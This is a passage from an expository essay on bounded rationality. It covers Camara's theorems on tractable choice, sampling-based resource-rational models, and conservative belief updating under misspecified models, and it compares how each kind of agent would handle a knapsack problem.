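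If the agent's choices aren't interchangeable, it can allow for some interactions between them. For example, someone might choose a city to live in, sunscreen and a winter coat. The values of the sunscreen and the coat depend on the city but not on each other, so she can plan her purchases for each possible city and then choose where to live. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. His second theorem shows that a tractable agent that maximizes expected utility must choose as if it used this method with small brackets. The theorem assumes that no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems in less than exponential time, even with a short advice string for each input length. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

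An agent may do much better if it gives up this consistency. Suppose it wants to maximize the expected square root of its total income and faces 98 choices. Each choice is between a private ticket, which pays 1 with probability 1%, and a common ticket, which pays 1 with probability 2%. At most one private ticket can pay, while the common tickets either all pay or all fail. An agent that considers each choice separately always takes the common ticket. It then has a 2% chance of receiving 98, so the expected square root of its income is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

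A greedy agent makes the choices in order, each time taking the ticket that adds most to what it already has. It first takes a common ticket. A second common ticket would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while a private ticket adds 0.01, so it takes private tickets for the other 97 choices. Its expected utility is 0.02 + 0.97 = 0.99, five times as much. With 9,998 choices and the probabilities scaled down to match, it gets about fifty times as much.

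Camara proves that this gap is unavoidable for a large class of goals, including the square root of income. Unless P/poly contains NP, no tractable agent whose choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result as the number of choices grows. The greedy method is tractable and always achieves at least half of the best possible result. But no continuous utility function explains its choices, so an observer could call an agent that uses it irrational even though that agent is more successful.

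These theorems concern patterns of choice across all menus. An agent can still choose well from any one menu by storing the answer, just as a computer can store the answer to a single knapsack problem. The theorems don't explain how an agent forms beliefs, because each menu already includes the agent's probabilities.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara responds to the possible objection that the worst case is the wrong standard for tractability. Camara's example is a method that takes a minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. An agent that gives up after a minute and settles for something worse is tractable and may be sensible, but it isn't rational in the strict sense, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that the definition of rationality should be made more flexible, rather than the worst-case standard.

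### Deciding from a few samples

Psychologists have explained human errors with the idea that computation uses resources. Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* describes how they first compared people with ideal Bayesians, then with agents that weigh the benefit of a more accurate answer against the resources needed to compute it. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call the second approach resource-rational analysis.

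Many of these models replace exact probabilities with random samples. The agent draws a few hypotheses, with chances equal or close to their posterior probabilities, and acts on them. Suppose option A is better than option B with probability 0.7. An agent that computed this probability would always choose A and be right 70% of the time. An agent that draws a single sample chooses A 70% of the time and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Following the majority of three samples raises this to 61%. If drawing each sample is as bad for the agent as losing 3 percentage points of accuracy, it should draw only one.

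Sampling could explain posterior matching, in which the spread of people's answers resembles the posterior distribution. If 70% of people choose A, each person may have drawn one sample from the posterior. Davis points out that standard rational analysis can't justify the pattern, since everyone would be right more often by choosing A. But matching can be the better policy for an agent with certain limits on memory.

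But sampling doesn't always make the problem tractable. The investor could simulate reports because she had a program that produced them. An agent that samples hypotheses must draw them from the posterior, which may be as hard as computing the posterior. Davis notes that approximate inference can also be intractable, and that in some cases a simple non-Bayesian rule performs better with the same resources.

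Davis proposes that psychologists also ask how agents represent their uncertainty, because the representation can determine which computations are easy. With the ten signalled securities, for example, an agent that keeps ten counts can update exactly without samples.

### Who finds the best use of limited resources

All these models assume that the agent uses its limited resources in the best way, but finding the best way can take more resources than the agent has. In the bet on a random number, the agent should stop dividing near 300,000. To work this out, it needs to know how common primes are and how often large numbers have no small factors. That research could easily cost more than the $54 it is worth. If the agent must also decide how much research to do, it faces the same problem with that decision.

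In the model of Halpern and colleagues, an algorithm's complexity can include the difficulty of finding it. This makes the penalty for computation more realistic, but the agent must still find the algorithm that is best after the penalty.

A common reply is that the agent doesn't have to do the optimizing. Evolution may have supplied a good method, the agent may have learned one from experience, or the optimum may be only the analyst's tool for predicting behaviour. Each of these answers needs different evidence. Evolution and learning are search processes, and neither is known to solve NP-hard problems quickly. They can produce methods that work well on common problems, but those methods aren't necessarily the best. Boundedly rational inductive agents can learn without a regress, though they may need an enormous number of rounds.

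If the analyst does the optimizing and the agent does not, the model is another as-if model. It may predict well, but it does not explain why the agent uses the method. Davis similarly argues that resource-rational models can show why a pattern of behaviour would be sensible without explaining how people come to have it.

### Moving only part of the way

An agent may also have a reason to depart from Bayes' rule that has nothing to do with the cost of computing. Under conservative updating, it works out the Bayesian posterior but moves its belief only a fraction γ of the way there:

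new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief) + γ × (Bayesian posterior).

With γ = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With γ = 0.5, evidence that should raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 raises it to only 0.625.

Bervoets and colleagues show that such caution, which psychologists have usually treated as an error, can help an agent when none of its candidate models is true. Suppose a machine produces a 1 with probability 2/3, but the agent considers only two models, one giving a probability of 3/4 and the other 1/4. A Bayesian agent becomes certain of the first model, because it is closer to the truth, and then always predicts a 1 with probability 3/4. A conservative agent whose γ shrinks slowly, for instance as 1/n after n observations, ends up assigning probability 5/6 to the first model. It then predicts a 1 with the true probability, 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3.

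In general, Bervoets and colleagues prove that such an agent's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its models, while a Bayesian's converge to those of the best single model. If one of the models is true, both agents learn it. For the agent's predictions to converge, γ must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning. If γ stays constant, the agent's beliefs may keep fluctuating, although they stay mostly near the best mixture when γ is small.

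Better predictions don't always mean better beliefs about which state is true. Suppose a signal called "high" has probability 2/3 in the true state and 1/3 in the other. An agent that wrongly thinks these probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10 takes the signal as evidence for the wrong state. A Bayesian with this mistaken model becomes certain of the wrong state, while conservative updating leaves the agent with a belief of 7/24, or 29%, in the true one. If the agent instead thinks the probabilities are 9/10 and 1/10, it overestimates how strongly the signal favors the true state. A Bayesian then becomes certain of the true state, while the conservative agent's belief in it stops at 17/24, or 71%. Conservative updating therefore helps identify the state only when a Bayesian would have settled on the wrong one.

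The rule doesn't reduce computation by itself, because the agent still computes the Bayesian posterior at every step. Bervoets and colleagues suggest that an agent could reduce computation indirectly by deliberately using simple models whose posteriors are easy to compute, and relying on mixtures of them to match a complicated reality. Their result also holds if the agent replaces the posterior with a noisy estimate that is right on average. A single sample from the posterior is such an estimate, so an agent could combine conservative updating with sampling.

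The knapsack agent of Bossaerts and colleagues uses an averaging rule that looks similar, but the rule moves beliefs towards a signal of 0 or 1 instead of towards a Bayesian posterior, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent facing a single knapsack also doesn't need protection against the possibility that all its candidates are false, because if it considers all 82 filled knapsacks in the ten-item instance, one of them is the best.

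### What each agent would do with a knapsack

None of these models was designed for the knapsack problem, but their assumptions imply different behaviour. (A boundedly rational inductive agent is missing from the table because its theory allows any choice on a single knapsack.)

| Agent | When it stops searching | What it believes when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for each set it tries | When no further plan of search is worth its cost | A probability, often well short of certainty, that its set is the best |
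| Has a few memory states | When it has to decide | One of a few levels of confidence, which depends on the order of its trials |
| Chooses consistently and tractably | When its method finishes | No prediction, since the theory covers only choices |
| Draws samples | After a few draws, if draws are costly | Rough frequencies, such as two draws out of three |
| Updates conservatively | No prediction | Something between its old belief and the Bayesian posterior |

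The first agent's stopping point is easy to calculate if, like the agent in the ten-item example, it considers every ranking of the 82 filled knapsacks equally likely and never tries the same knapsack twice. After k trials, the next knapsack has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the best so far. If an improvement is worth 4 cents on average and a trial costs 0.2 cents, the agent should stop after about 20 trials, when it is only 24% sure that it has found the best knapsack. If an improvement is worth 8 cents, it should stop after about 40 trials, when it is 49% sure.

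An agent that pays for each trial searches longer when the reward is higher. An agent whose only limit is memory already uses that memory as well as it can, so a higher reward changes nothing, but a pencil and paper would help it. The two could also differ if an experimenter showed them every set and its value for free, in different orders. The agent that pays only for its own trials would reach the same belief each time, while the agent with a few memory states might not. People who solved knapsacks for money tended to keep the items they packed first, as we would expect if their memory were limited, though costly search could produce the same habit.

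To detect sampling, the experimenter could give the agent the same knapsack problem again after the agent has forgotten its first attempt. An agent that follows a fixed method will pack the same items, while one that relies on a few random draws will often pack different ones. Across repeated attempts, the items it considers most probable should appear most often.

Camara's theorems cover menus in which the agent can make each choice independently. A knapsack's weight limit removes that freedom, and if P ≠ NP, a tractable agent can't always choose the most valuable set of items, even though the values simply add up. An experimenter can test whether the agent's choices are still consistent only by offering it several knapsacks with overlapping lists of items. If the agent packs set A when set B would also fit, and elsewhere packs B when A would also fit, no strict ranking of sets explains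 its choices. If it never does this but still misses the most valuable set, it may be consistently maximizing something simpler than value.

Conservative updating is easiest to detect with a proof. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.4 to item 2 belonging in the best knapsack, and the experimenter shows it a complete proof that the item does belong. An agent that follows the proof and applies Bayes' rule moves to 1 at once. With γ = 0.5, a conservative agent moves only to 0.7, even though it has nothing left to compute.
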